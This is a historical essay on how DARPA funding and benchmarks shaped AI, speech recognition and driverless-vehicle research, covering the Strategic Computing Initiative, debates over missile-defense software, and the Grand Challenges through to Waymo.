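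Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 natural language processing researchers. The older ones remembered a small community funded by "patient money" from DARPA, which required no deliverables. People judged a demonstration by whether it amazed them. One interviewee blamed the shift to metrics on Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted to see them every year. That was some 15 years after Wayne's program began, perhaps because evaluation with metrics took longer to spread from speech to research on written text. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but the norm a decade later.

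The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether this was good. Some regretted that funders had dropped ideas that did not score well immediately. Their main example was neural networks, which remained out of favor until about 2011. If so, that would be a serious mistake, since much of today's AI depends on them. Others said that scores had brought people together and got rid of methods that were elegant but didn't work.

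It is also unclear how much of this DARPA caused. Widder and colleagues cite the interviews as evidence that the Pentagon's switch from patient funding to benchmarks (standard scored tests) changed the field's course and culture. But Widder and Gururaja worked on both studies, so one adds little independent support to the other. Some interviewees gave other explanations, such as the arrival of people from machine learning and the field becoming too large for researchers to rely on knowing one another. Document search researchers had used shared tests since the 1960s. DARPA probably sped up the adoption of benchmarks in speech and language research and made them harder to ignore, because a team's next grant could depend on them.

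Shared tests seem to have hindered interpretability in two ways. First, a team gained nothing in the rankings by being able to explain its system's output, so it had little reason to prefer a method that people could follow. Church and Hestness complain that papers came to report better numbers but offer less insight. Second, the interviews suggest that work on interpretability was delayed. Researchers described a cycle in which a new method first produces a rush of papers with higher scores on one task after another. Research on the method's flaws, including work on interpretability and bias, becomes prominent only when the easy gains run out, and by then other people may already be using the method.

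### What an average leaves out

A lower error rate means fewer mistakes, but an average doesn't show how reliable a system is for each speaker. One speech system with an average word error rate of 5% might have that rate for every speaker, while another might have a rate of 2% for nine speakers out of ten and 32% for the tenth, who has an unfamiliar accent. A soldier with that accent would find the second system almost useless.

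Test recordings can also be too similar to the recordings that a team used to build its system. Jack Godfrey, who helped create a standard collection of recorded telephone conversations, noticed that systems did much worse on sponsors' real tasks than on academic tests. Church and Hestness call this "Godfrey's gap". A system learns from the data available during training, but people then use it on new topics, slang and places. Once funding agencies could see the failures, they were willing to pay for some kinds of reliability, and they encouraged research on adapting systems to new subjects and on "surprise" languages.

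The same problem remains with current AI models, most of which were developed with commercial funding. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that researchers at Google built from 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions form 136 groups of four closely related versions of one task. When models had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 86%.

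Some drop is inevitable, because small error rates compound. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The five models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The rest came from questions it sometimes got right. A single try can easily miss this second kind of failure, and a person who has seen the model succeed may trust it the next time.

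The stricter score also separated models that had looked similar. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 when consistency was required. These figures probably exaggerate how often the models fail at simple tasks in general, because the researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Kelly and colleagues measured consistency but not harm, so miscounting a coffee mug lowers a model's score as much as any other mistake.

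## The Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983 to 1993

The speech research that DARPA revived in 1984 was part of the Strategic Computing Initiative, a program that spent about $1 billion over ten years on faster computers and machine intelligence. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives a detailed history of the program. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its funding before it was finished, and never gave Roland and Shiman full access to its files. They partly made up for the limited access with interviews and with papers from the attics and garages of former employees.

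### Selling the program to Congress

The initiative was originally the idea of Robert Kahn, the director of IPTO, who proposed in September 1982 to spend up to $730 million over six years on microelectronics, faster computers and AI. Kahn was sure that military uses would follow, but thought it pointless to predict what they would be or when they would arrive. He liked to compare researchers to Lewis and Clark, who would not have needed their expedition if they had known what they would find.

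Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, agreed with the goals but not with how they were presented. Members of Congress and their aides had told him that a request of this size needed a clear practical benefit, so he asked for specific applications with target dates. When Kahn went into the hospital in September 1983, Cooper assigned the rewrite of the proposal to Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just arrived from Xerox.

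Conway's team reversed Kahn's argument. Kahn had expected better chips to lead to better computers, better computers to AI, and AI to military uses. DARPA's finished plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), starts with the military uses. They determine what the AI software must do, which determines what computers and chips the researchers need. DARPA chose one application for each service: an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, a pilot's associate for the Air Force and a battle management system for the Navy.

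The services had not necessarily asked for these things. Kahn had wanted an underwater vehicle, but the Navy already had secret research on underwater navigation. DARPA therefore switched to a land vehicle for the Army, which had no plans to use one. The military demand here was largely DARPA's guess about what the services would eventually want. Two eminent computer engineers, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, objected to this while serving on a Pentagon advisory panel in 1984. Everett thought the military needed a better understanding of its own problems more than it needed computing power. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that weren't ready for them.

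Cooper also cited competition from Japan when he made his case to Congress. The Japanese government had announced a program to build intelligent "Fifth Generation" computers, and many legislators feared that Japan would hurt the American computer industry as it had hurt the car industry. Cooper visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind, but he later admitted to using the threat "unabashedly" anyway. A senior congressional aide urged DARPA to ask for more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. President Reagan signed the appropriation in December 1983. A few months later, according to a news report by Schwartz, Pentagon officials were telling Congress that the side with the better technology would win future "wars by computer".

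### What the program did to AI funding

This was new money, so DARPA did not have to cut its existing computer research. The table shows all federal spending on AI research in the program's first five years, in millions of dollars, with the initiative separated from the rest. It rearranges figures that Goldstein published in 1992 and the National Research Council reproduced.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
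|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86 |
| Applied research outside the initiative | 12.5 | 31 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 73 |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| Total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Pentagon's part of the total | 88.6 | 132.6 | 217.5 | 220.5 | 229 |
| Pentagon's share | 84% | 84% | 86% | 86% | 84% |
| Applied share without the initiative | 22% | 33% | 40% | 48% | 46% |
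| Applied share with the initiative | 58% | 60% | 68% | 67% | 69% |

In 1984 the Pentagon spent $88.6 million on AI research, $77.6 million of it through DARPA. This was 83.9% of the $105.6 million total. By 1988 total spending had grown by about 160%, to $274 million, and the Pentagon's share was almost unchanged at $229 million, or 83.6%.

The initiative shifted money toward applied research more than it changed who sponsored the work. In 1984, applied research would have received 22% of funding without the initiative ($12.5 million of $56.6 million). With it, the share was 58% ($61.5 million of $105.6 million).

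That jump is partly due to labeling, because DARPA budgeted the whole initiative as applied research. In its plan for 1984, only $6 million of the $50 million was for the three military applications. Another $26 million was for general work on AI software, computers and chips, and $16 million was for shared equipment and networks. Much of the "applied" money therefore paid for the kind of research Kahn had originally wanted. But part of the jump was real, because the applied share also rose outside the initiative, from 22% to 46%.

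The Pentagon's spending on basic AI research rose from $32.1 million to $51 million. Civilian agencies' spending grew faster, from $12 million to $35 million, so the Pentagon's share fell from 73% to 59%. A researcher with no interest in military applications could probably find money more easily in 1988 than in 1984.

### The autonomous land vehicle

DARPA wanted a robot scout that could plan a cross-country route of up to 50 kilometers, drive at up to 60 kilometers an hour, and identify targets when it arrived. DARPA estimated that the vision system would need between 10 billion and 100 billion instructions per second, while the most powerful conventional computers of the time could execute 30 million to 40 million. Clinton Kelly, who ran the project, asked vision researchers what progress they thought was realistic and then added about 20%. They objected, and he settled for a schedule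 that they still considered too hard.

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the vehicle, a white fiberglass box on eight wheels, nine feet wide and ten feet high. At its first demonstration, in May 1985, it had to follow a paved road for a kilometer. According to the Good Science Project, a group that writes about how to organize research, one program found the edges of the road in the camera's picture and worked out where the center was. A second program compared the result with the previous few pictures. If the road seemed to have jumped somewhere unlikely, the vehicle ignored the new picture and continued along a path based on the earlier ones. It finished in about 1,000 seconds, which is walking pace, and steered by the current picture for about 85% of the way.

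Progress was quick at first. In November 1985 the vehicle used a laser range finder and a stored map to drive a harder course at up to 10 kilometers an hour, without falling back on old pictures. In 1986 it reached 20 kilometers an hour on a track with some obstacles. In the summer of 1987 it chose its own route over open country and drove around gullies, bushes and rocks.

But the vehicle was unreliable. A change in the light or a few shadows could make it behave differently from one day to the next. One program for avoiding obstacles worked on the demonstration road but failed in a parking lot. Martin Marietta was working for a score, like the teams in the annual speech evaluations, but it also had the advantage of knowing the road.

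The vehicle's engineers sometimes began preparing for a demonstration six months ahead, which left little time to try new software from the universities. Much of that software was also late, because DARPA had signed the contract for the vehicle before most of the contracts for the vision research it depended on. After the demonstration of November 1987, Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, complained to DARPA that the program was "too much demo-driven". DARPA gave up the milestones and canceled the vehicle in April 1988. The Army showed little interest in keeping it, and one officer pointed out that its size, slow speed and white color would make it an easy target.

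### The pilot's associate

The pilot's associate was supposed to act as an extra crew member. It would take over routine chores, detect early signs of a malfunction, suggest tactics and respond to simple spoken commands. Its designers divided the work among five expert systems, also called knowledge-based systems, which DARPA had turned to after Shakey.

The Air Force was much keener on this project than the Army was on its robot. DARPA paid Lockheed $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million, and each company agreed to cover half the development costs because it hoped for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter.

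In March 1988 Lockheed's version flew a simulated mission. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The computers took 180 minutes to run the 30-minute mission, but everybody expected faster computers within a few years. After this success the Air Force hoped to have the system in aircraft within three years. In another successful demonstration in November 1989, Lockheed's system coped with less perfect sensor data.

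By about 1991 it was clear that the Pilot's Associate would not be ready for combat. Making the software fast enough proved easier than solving its other problems. Its separate expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and Lockheed had to invent a way for them to infer the pilot's intentions. The software also could not recognize certain maneuvers or predict where the two aircraft would end up after them.

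Two Air Force officers in charge of the project, Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, wrote in 1991 that researchers also lacked techniques for verifying such systems, and that this was "quickly becoming a program issue". By then the contractors had been working for about five years. Verification seems to have become urgent only when the Air Force wanted to put the system in a real cockpit.

### Battle management for the Navy

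DARPA's plan for the Navy was the most ambitious of the three. A computer would display the whole battle area, rank the enemy's possible intentions, simulate different responses and write the orders for the one the commander chose.

It would also explain its rankings. In 1983 DARPA presented this to the military as one of the strengths of expert systems, in contrast to "black boxes" whose workings users cannot inspect. For example, a system might warn of an attack on a convoy because a submarine left port two days ago and could now be within range. An officer who knows the submarine has turned back can see which assumption is out of date and ignore the warning. Such an explanation lists the rules the program applied, but it doesn't show whether they are good rules.

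The project soon split into several systems. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, the developers set up their computers in a room near the operations center and connected them to the live data the center used. Naval officers tried each version and reported its problems. In August 1986 the developers demonstrated the first of five planned expert systems, which tracked each ship's readiness and helped the staff decide which ships to send. By 1987, tasks that had taken 15 hours took as little as 90 minutes.

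A related system went to sea in 1986, although it could not yet keep up with events in real time. Most of its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so they made up data that they hoped resembled the real data. Twice a year they gave the Navy a new version and waited to hear how it had performed.

The Good Science Project counts battle management as a clear success, and the Navy did get a usable system. But the first system to enter service did one of the easier jobs in the plan. It dealt with ships' readiness, which is largely a matter of record and so easier to assess than an enemy's intentions. The staff at Pearl Harbor could also check the computer's suggestions before any ship moved.

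### What outlasted the program

Carnegie Mellon had also built its own test vehicle with DARPA's money. Most of the project's software followed rules written by hand, but in 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at the university, described a neural network for steering the vehicle. In 1995 a later vehicle steered itself for 98% of a trip from Washington to San Diego, nine years before DARPA's first race for driverless vehicles. It couldn't steer itself at night on new asphalt in Kansas that had no painted lines.

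The commercial results were disappointing. Several companies sold expensive computers designed for LISP, the main programming language of AI research. Their business grew with the program, then collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up. DARPA also backed Thinking Machines Corporation, which built computers with thousands of processors working at once. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book, reports that 90% of these machines went to federal agencies or defense contractors before the company went bankrupt. But the reviewer, John Alic, thinks calling the program a failure would be misleading, because its goals kept changing and complex technologies can take decades to mature. After about 1990 the remaining work became part of a government-wide supercomputing program that had little to do with machine intelligence.

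The best-known product of DARPA's AI research in these years is DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which planned the movement of troops and supplies. Logistics was not one of the three original applications, but the advisory panel on which Brooks and Everett served had suggested it in 1984. Such planning is difficult because one late ship can disrupt the schedule of every unit waiting for its cargo. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, says that during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and produced plans in hours that would have taken weeks with older methods. The textbook also reports DARPA's statement that this one application more than repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI.

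Writers on AI often repeat that claim, which can be tested against Goldstein's figures. From 1984 to 1988 DARPA spent $176.7 million on basic AI research and $558.5 million on applied AI research, or about $735 million in total. DART would have had to save more than that to repay DARPA's full investment, which also included AI research in the 1960s and 1970s. Savings that large are conceivable, because moving half a million troops to the Gulf was very expensive. But measuring them would require an estimate of what the same deployment would have cost with the old planning tools. Russell and Norvig give none, and the claim came from the agency whose spending it justified. Some of the benefit may also have come from better databases and displays, which don't require AI. DART was clearly useful, but there is no good evidence that it repaid the whole investment.

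### Software that nobody could test

Planners could read DART's schedule and correct it before anybody sailed. The program's critics were more worried about weapons that would leave no time for this. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of an electronic discussion group at Xerox. It incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles that opponents called "Star Wars". (One of CPSR's founding members was Lucy Suchman, who four decades later helped write the study of Pentagon solicitations with Widder and Gururaja.)

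CPSR's members objected to Strategic Computing partly because they did not want to help build "killer robots". They also argued that the machines would be unreliable. Severo Ornstein and the AI pioneer Terry Winograd said computers were too unpredictable to control nuclear weapons. Programmers prepare software for the situations they can foresee, but an enemy will try to create unforeseen ones, and nobody can test the software in a realistic nuclear war to find out what the programmers missed.

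DARPA's own plan gives an example of the problem from a then-recent conflict. Four aircraft approached a computerized radar in a group and then scattered in four directions. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost them all. The fix was simple, but programmers at home needed several days to write it, test it and get it to the front. DARPA concluded that the military needed more intelligent software, with rules that people could change quickly. A critic could reply that such software would also have more ways to behave unexpectedly.

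David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for the Navy, made the most careful version of the argument. In 1985 he resigned from a panel that advised the government on computing for missile defense, and explained why in a set of essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. In outline, with some added examples, he reasoned as follows:

1. If a bridge holds a 10-ton truck and a 20-ton truck, it will almost certainly hold a 15-ton truck, because its behavior changes smoothly with the load. Software is different. A tiny change in the input can send a program down a path that no earlier test has touched.
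2. Testing every path is hopeless. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2^100 possible combinations. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years.
3. Programmers therefore depend on real use to reveal the remaining errors. No large program works properly the first time.
4. A defense against nuclear missiles would get its first real use in a nuclear war, against weapons and decoys that its designers knew only partly. The battle would be over in an hour or so, much too soon for anyone to correct the program.
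5. So even if the software happened to work, nobody could have good reason to trust it beforehand.

DARPA never gave a full answer. It had admitted in its plan that missile defense would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems. When Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked Cooper whether a president would have time to decide before such a system fired, he dismissed the question as hypothetical and suggested that Biden was turning the hearing into a "carnival". The senators were asking about human control, and Cooper's answer did not address testing either. Roland and Shiman report that Cooper did not expect missile defense to succeed in his lifetime and was glad to hand DARPA's share of the research to a separate office. Jacky, who opposed the program, recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* "blustering responses" from its advocates in the Defense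 Department.

The panel that Parnas had left gave a better reply in December 1985. It judged that programmers could write the software if the system's designers made the task easier, for instance by dividing the defense into parts that needed little coordination. Engineers could then test each part separately, and one failure would not disable the rest. Other computer scientists pointed out that no principle of their field limits how long a correct program can be, and that very large programs already ran telephone exchanges.

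These are good answers to the claim that the software is impossible to write, but weaker ones to Parnas's claim that nobody could trust it. Telephone companies learn about their errors from millions of real calls every day. Parts that pass their tests separately may still all fail together if the enemy does something no tester imagined.

Nobody built the shield, so the argument has never been tested directly. The nearest evidence comes from smaller systems. In February 1991, during the same war in which DART became well known, a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, explained why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second. Binary arithmetic cannot represent a tenth exactly, so the computer lost about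 0.000000095 seconds with each count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, its clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. The Army had not expected crews to run a battery for that long without restarting it, and corrected software did not arrive until the day after the attack.

Testers could have found this error in peacetime by leaving a battery switched on for four days, although the critics were right that war creates conditions testers do not think of. Israel's Iron Dome, which has intercepted short-range rockets since 2011, is better evidence against them. Its software usually makes good decisions within seconds, but its engineers have been able to learn from thousands of real rockets. A defense against a large nuclear attack would have to work the first time, as Parnas said. The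 Pentagon is now paying for another national missile shield, Golden Dome, while asking Congress to cut its budget for operational testing.

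## The DARPA Grand Challenges for driverless vehicles, 2004 to 2007

Twelve years after DARPA canceled its robot scout, Congress decided that the Army should have driverless vehicles. *Public Law 106–398*, the defense authorization law for fiscal 2001, set a goal that one-third of operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. It also reserved $100 million for joint programs in which DARPA and the services would demonstrate unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles.

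The definitions made the goal easier to meet than it sounds. Only vehicles from Future Combat Systems, a planned new generation of Army equipment, counted toward the total, and a vehicle that a soldier steered by remote control would qualify as unmanned. Congress demanded cost estimates through 2030 and schedules, but set no safety or reliability standards for the vehicles.

### Why DARPA offered a prize

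According to *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008), the consensus was that the Pentagon's existing research programs on unmanned ground vehicles would not deliver the necessary technology. Congress had authorized DARPA to award cash prizes for research with a potential military use, which gave the agency another option.

Unlike a research contract, which a team can win with a convincing proposal, a prize requires a machine that works. DARPA (2006) told Congress that a race would let it compare many complete vehicles directly and would attract people who had never worked with the Pentagon. It had reportedly expected about six teams for the first race, but 106 applied. One of the organizers told AFCEA, a military electronics association, that the agency planned to repeat the contest until somebody won or its authority to award prizes ran out in 2007.

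The competition was also cheap for DARPA. Teams could not charge their costs to a government contract, so sponsors such as Volkswagen and Intel paid for much of the work. For the 2005 race DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the event and $2 million on the prize. The total was less than half of what it had paid two companies for the Pilot's Associate in the 1980s, even before adjusting for inflation. By 2007 DARPA had partly gone back to contracts, and Carnegie Mellon's team had one that year while also competing for the prize.

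### Three races

The figures below come from DARPA, The Engineer's *Boss wins the race*, and the two winning teams' papers, one led by Urmson at Carnegie Mellon and the other, *Stanley* (2006), by Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 13 | October 8 | November 3 |
| Course | 142 miles of desert, from California to Nevada | 132 miles of desert around Primm, Nevada | About 53 miles, mostly streets on a former air base, with traffic |
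| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Winner | None | Stanley (Stanford) | Boss (Carnegie Mellon) |
| Winning time | None | 6 h 53 min 58 s | 4 h 10 min 20 s |
| First prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million |

One vehicle finished over the time limit in 2005, as did two of the six finishers in 2007. Only three of those six completed the course without human help.

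In the first race, one vehicle crashed into a fence and another went into reverse when it reached some sagebrush. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm got the farthest, about seven miles, before it took a hairpin turn too fast. The next day DARPA announced a second race (DARPA, 2014). It was held nineteen months after the first, and all but one of the starters went farther than Sandstorm had in the first race.

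DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could drive the whole course, so the hard part was the software. Two hours before the start in 2005, each team received a disk with 2,935 points along the route, the width of the corridor and the speed limits. The vehicles didn't need to plan a route, but they had to find the road and avoid obstacles. In Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side, Stanley drove on average 66 centimeters to the right of the corridor's center. Thrun's team suspects that driving that much farther left would have been fatal in many places.

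### How Stanley found drivable ground

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with five laser range finders on its roof. Each laser pointed downward at a different angle and measured a line across the ground, up to about 25 meters ahead. As the car moved, these lines swept over the terrain and gave the computer a three-dimensional cloud of points.

The software divided the ground into a grid and looked for sudden changes in height. In the simplest version of the test, it marked a square as containing an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 centimeters. It marked squares with laser readings but no such difference as drivable, and squares with no readings as unknown.

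On bumpy ground this simple test found obstacles that weren't there. On the team's test data, it marked 12.6% of drivable ground as an obstacle. The computer used an estimate of the car's tilt to calculate where each laser beam had landed, and an error of half a degree would make a point 30 meters away appear about 26 centimeters too high or too low. Equipment that measured tilt accurately enough would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

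The team noticed that the error depended on time. It was small when the lasers measured two points at nearly the same moment, and it grew as the gap between the readings got longer. So the team replaced the simple test with a probabilistic one, in which the computer marks an obstacle if

P(|height difference| > δ) > α

Here δ is the critical height and α is a confidence threshold. The computer treats the height difference as normally distributed, with a variance proportional to the time between the two readings.

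Suppose that the height threshold δ is 15 centimeters, the probability threshold α is 95%, and two points appear to differ in height by 20 centimeters. If the readings are a tenth of a second apart, the standard deviation might be 2 centimeters. The chance that the real difference exceeds 15 centimeters is then over 99%, so the computer marks an obstacle. If the readings are 2.5 seconds apart, the variance is 25 times as large and the standard deviation is 10 centimeters. The chance falls to 69%, below α, so the computer leaves the square unmarked.

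The team set the thresholds by having a person drive the vehicle over clear ground. The software labeled the strip under the vehicle as drivable and a strip on each side as obstacles, then adjusted its settings to fit those labels. The labels were crude because much of the ground at the sides was also flat. Even so, this tuning and the probabilistic test together cut false alarms from 12.6% of drivable ground to 0.002%, while the share of the side strips marked as obstacles hardly changed.

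The lasers could reliably find obstacles about 22 meters away, far enough to drive at 25 miles an hour, but the team thought it would need to drive at 35 to win. A camera could see 70 meters or more, but a road's color changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens. DARPA's land vehicle had been unable to handle such changes in the 1980s.

Stanley's software used laser data to learn what drivable ground looked like to the camera. It took a patch of ground just ahead that the lasers had shown to be drivable, located the same patch in the camera's picture, and learned its colors. It then looked for those colors farther away. Because it kept relearning, it could adjust from pavement to grass in less than a second. The software used the camera to control the car's speed but not its steering. If the camera picture showed no clear road for the next 40 meters, Stanley slowed to 25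 miles an hour so that it had time to check the ground with its lasers. Without the camera, the team estimates, Stanley would have finished about 11 minutes later and might have lost to Sandstorm.

### How reliable Stanley was

Thrun's team tracked the average distance Stanley drove between "catastrophic failures", which it defined as moments when a human driver had to take over. That distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. Stanley had no such failure in the last 418 miles before the qualifying event.

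Stanley's 418 miles without a failure are weaker evidence than they seem that it could finish a 132-mile race. If it failed at random once every 140 miles on average, it would still have had a 5% chance of driving 418 miles without a failure (e^(−418/140)), and only a 39% chance of getting through the race without one (e^(−132/140)).

During the race, the stream of laser data stalled 17 times, for up to about a second. The stalls put phantom obstacles on Stanley's map, and in four cases it swerved sharply to avoid them, once onto the bank beside the road. The road was empty, so Stanley lost only time, but with a truck coming the other way, one of the swerves could have killed somebody.

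### Boss in traffic

The 2007 race, called the Urban Challenge, added moving traffic. DARPA put 30 professional drivers on the course, in cars with safety cages, alongside the 11 robots.

Boss was a Chevrolet Tahoe whose software worked in three layers. The top layer chose which streets to take. The middle layer decided when to change lanes and whose turn it was at an intersection. The bottom layer generated possible paths for the next stretch of road and picked one based on each path's smoothness, distance from obstacles and distance from the middle of the lane.

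When Boss got stuck, it tried a series of increasingly drastic maneuvers, which the team named shimmy, jimmy, shake and bake. If it had not moved a meter in five minutes, it drove to a random spot nearby and started over. As with Shakey's repeated tries, the software could often recover without diagnosing the problem. In one qualifying run, Boss mistook a cloud of its own dust for an obstacle and turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute, until it had moved just enough for its sensors to detect that the space was empty.

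Urmson's team tested Boss in more than 250 driving situations, from stopping at a stop sign to getting through a jammed intersection, and let it drive itself more than 3,000 kilometers. One endurance test exposed a 2-millimeter gash in a wire that could cut off all the car's electrical power. Even so, Urmson and colleagues call the validation of urban driving systems "an unsolved problem". They warn that it is too easy to "teach to the test" and end up with a car that handles the listed situations but not a varied world. To reduce this risk, they let human drivers interact with Boss in unscripted traffic. They thought this made the car more robust but could not guarantee that it was correct.

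### What the rules rewarded and left out

In the desert, the prize went to the fastest vehicle that stayed on the course and finished in time. A vehicle that braked or swerved for no reason lost a few seconds, but the rules did not otherwise penalize it.

DARPA made careful driving part of the test in 2007. Its criteria included collisions, stop lines, following distance and precedence at intersections, according to *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007), a post on the research blog Nuit Blanche. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reported that the 150 officials who judged the vehicles carried copies of the California Driver Handbook. But DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, told The Engineer that many robots had made good decisions, so speed decided the result.

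The city course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and the teams did not face varied weather. DARPA protected people mainly through how it designed the events. It closed the desert route to the teams for more than two months before the 2005 race, and laid over four miles of barriers at the air base in 2007. A crew followed each robot and could stop it by remote control. These precautions seem to have worked, since the two collisions DARPA describes from 2007 were minor. In one, the robots from Cornell and MIT bumped sides at low speed while trying to share a lane.

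DARPA checked that vehicles were fit to race. In 2005 it watched videos, visited 118 teams and had each vehicle drive a 200-meter course three times, before a week of qualifying runs. But no team had to show how often its vehicle failed or what happened when it did.

The teams prepared for the specific race they were going to run. Stanley's radar was very good at detecting large obstacles ahead, such as abandoned vehicles, but its software sometimes stalled the computer during qualifying. The team also realized that Stanley was unlikely to meet large obstacles on the fast parts of the course, so they raced without the radar. This made sense for winning the $2 million prize, but a company that wanted to sell the car would have had to fix the software.

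### From the races to robotaxis

Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, was in the crowd at the 2005 race. A few years later he persuaded Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, to start a driverless car project at the company. Thrun tells the story in a contribution to *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020). Most of the project's early team had taken part in the races, including Chris Urmson from the Boss team and Michael Montemerlo, who had led Stanley's software development. The project became the company Waymo. Urmson left and cofounded Aurora, which develops driverless trucks.

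Some of the most useful hardware came from Team DAD, which lost the 2005 race after covering only 26 miles. Its spinning laser sensor could scan in every direction at once, and by 2007 Boss and several of its rivals carried a version made by Velodyne, the company behind the team.

The DARPA races brought together the people who started Google's self-driving car project. Thrun writes that self-driving cars would not exist without DARPA, but that is probably too strong, since his own team credited several earlier systems, one of them German, with impressive results in its paper.

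In November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but these caveats are unlikely to explain such a large difference. There is much less evidence on deaths, because American drivers average only a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three over the distance Waymo analyzed.

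Waymo's cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

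The Army has gained much less from the races. Oshkosh, which built one of the 2005 finishers, demonstrated an unmanned military supply truck within four months of the race. But in 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the combat vehicles of Future Combat Systems, the only ones Congress's one-third goal covered. In 2025 the Army halted another attempt, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, before buying it in quantity, and Army tanks and troop carriers still have crews.

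### Who paid for reliability

The military may have bought the capability, with civilian customers and regulators then paying to make it reliable. The sums are consistent with this reading. DARPA awarded $5.5 million in prizes over the three races, while Waymo raised $5.6 billion in a single funding round in 2024.

The standard of evidence rose too. Rules that took effect in 2014 required companies testing driverless cars on California roads to report how often a human driver had to take over. Thrun's team had collected much the same figure only for its own use. Waymo's crash analysis covers roughly 650,000 times as many miles as Stanley's clean run before the qualifying event.

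Sponsors and volunteers bore much of the cost of developing the vehicles, while the military, through DARPA, mostly supplied a goal, a deadline and a course. DARPA's prize produced the kind of reliability that the course tested, which was the ability to keep going for several hours without help. A car that needs help every 20 miles can't finish a 132-mile race, so Stanford's team wrote software that automatically restarted failed programs and sensors.

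Civilian funding did not automatically produce the capabilities that DARPA's challenges had not required. DARPA could leave pedestrians out because it used a closed course. Uber tested on public roads, and in 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Passengers cannot easily judge how often a driverless car will fail, pedestrians are not customers, and investors rather than passengers paid for most of the years of testing. A regulator's power to take cars off the road therefore probably matters more to safety than what passengers will pay.

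The military can't simply buy this reliability from robotaxi companies. Waymo's cars drive in cities that the company has mapped in advance, where most other drivers follow the rules. An army needs vehicles that can cross unmapped ground while an enemy tries to fool them, and Waymo's driving record provides little evidence about whether its cars could do that. DARPA's 2006 report to Congress described a vehicle that could operate safely in all environments as a remaining challenge, and neither the military nor the robotaxi companies have built one.

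### Later challenges

DARPA later offered prizes in other fields, including software security in the AI Cyber Challenge. Its later robot contests also tested for more kinds of failure. In the Robotics Challenge, which ended in 2015, robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door and turn a valve in a mock disaster area, while DARPA deliberately interrupted their radio links to human operators. In the final, DARPA also removed the safety ropes that had held the robots up in earlier trials, and many robots fell over.

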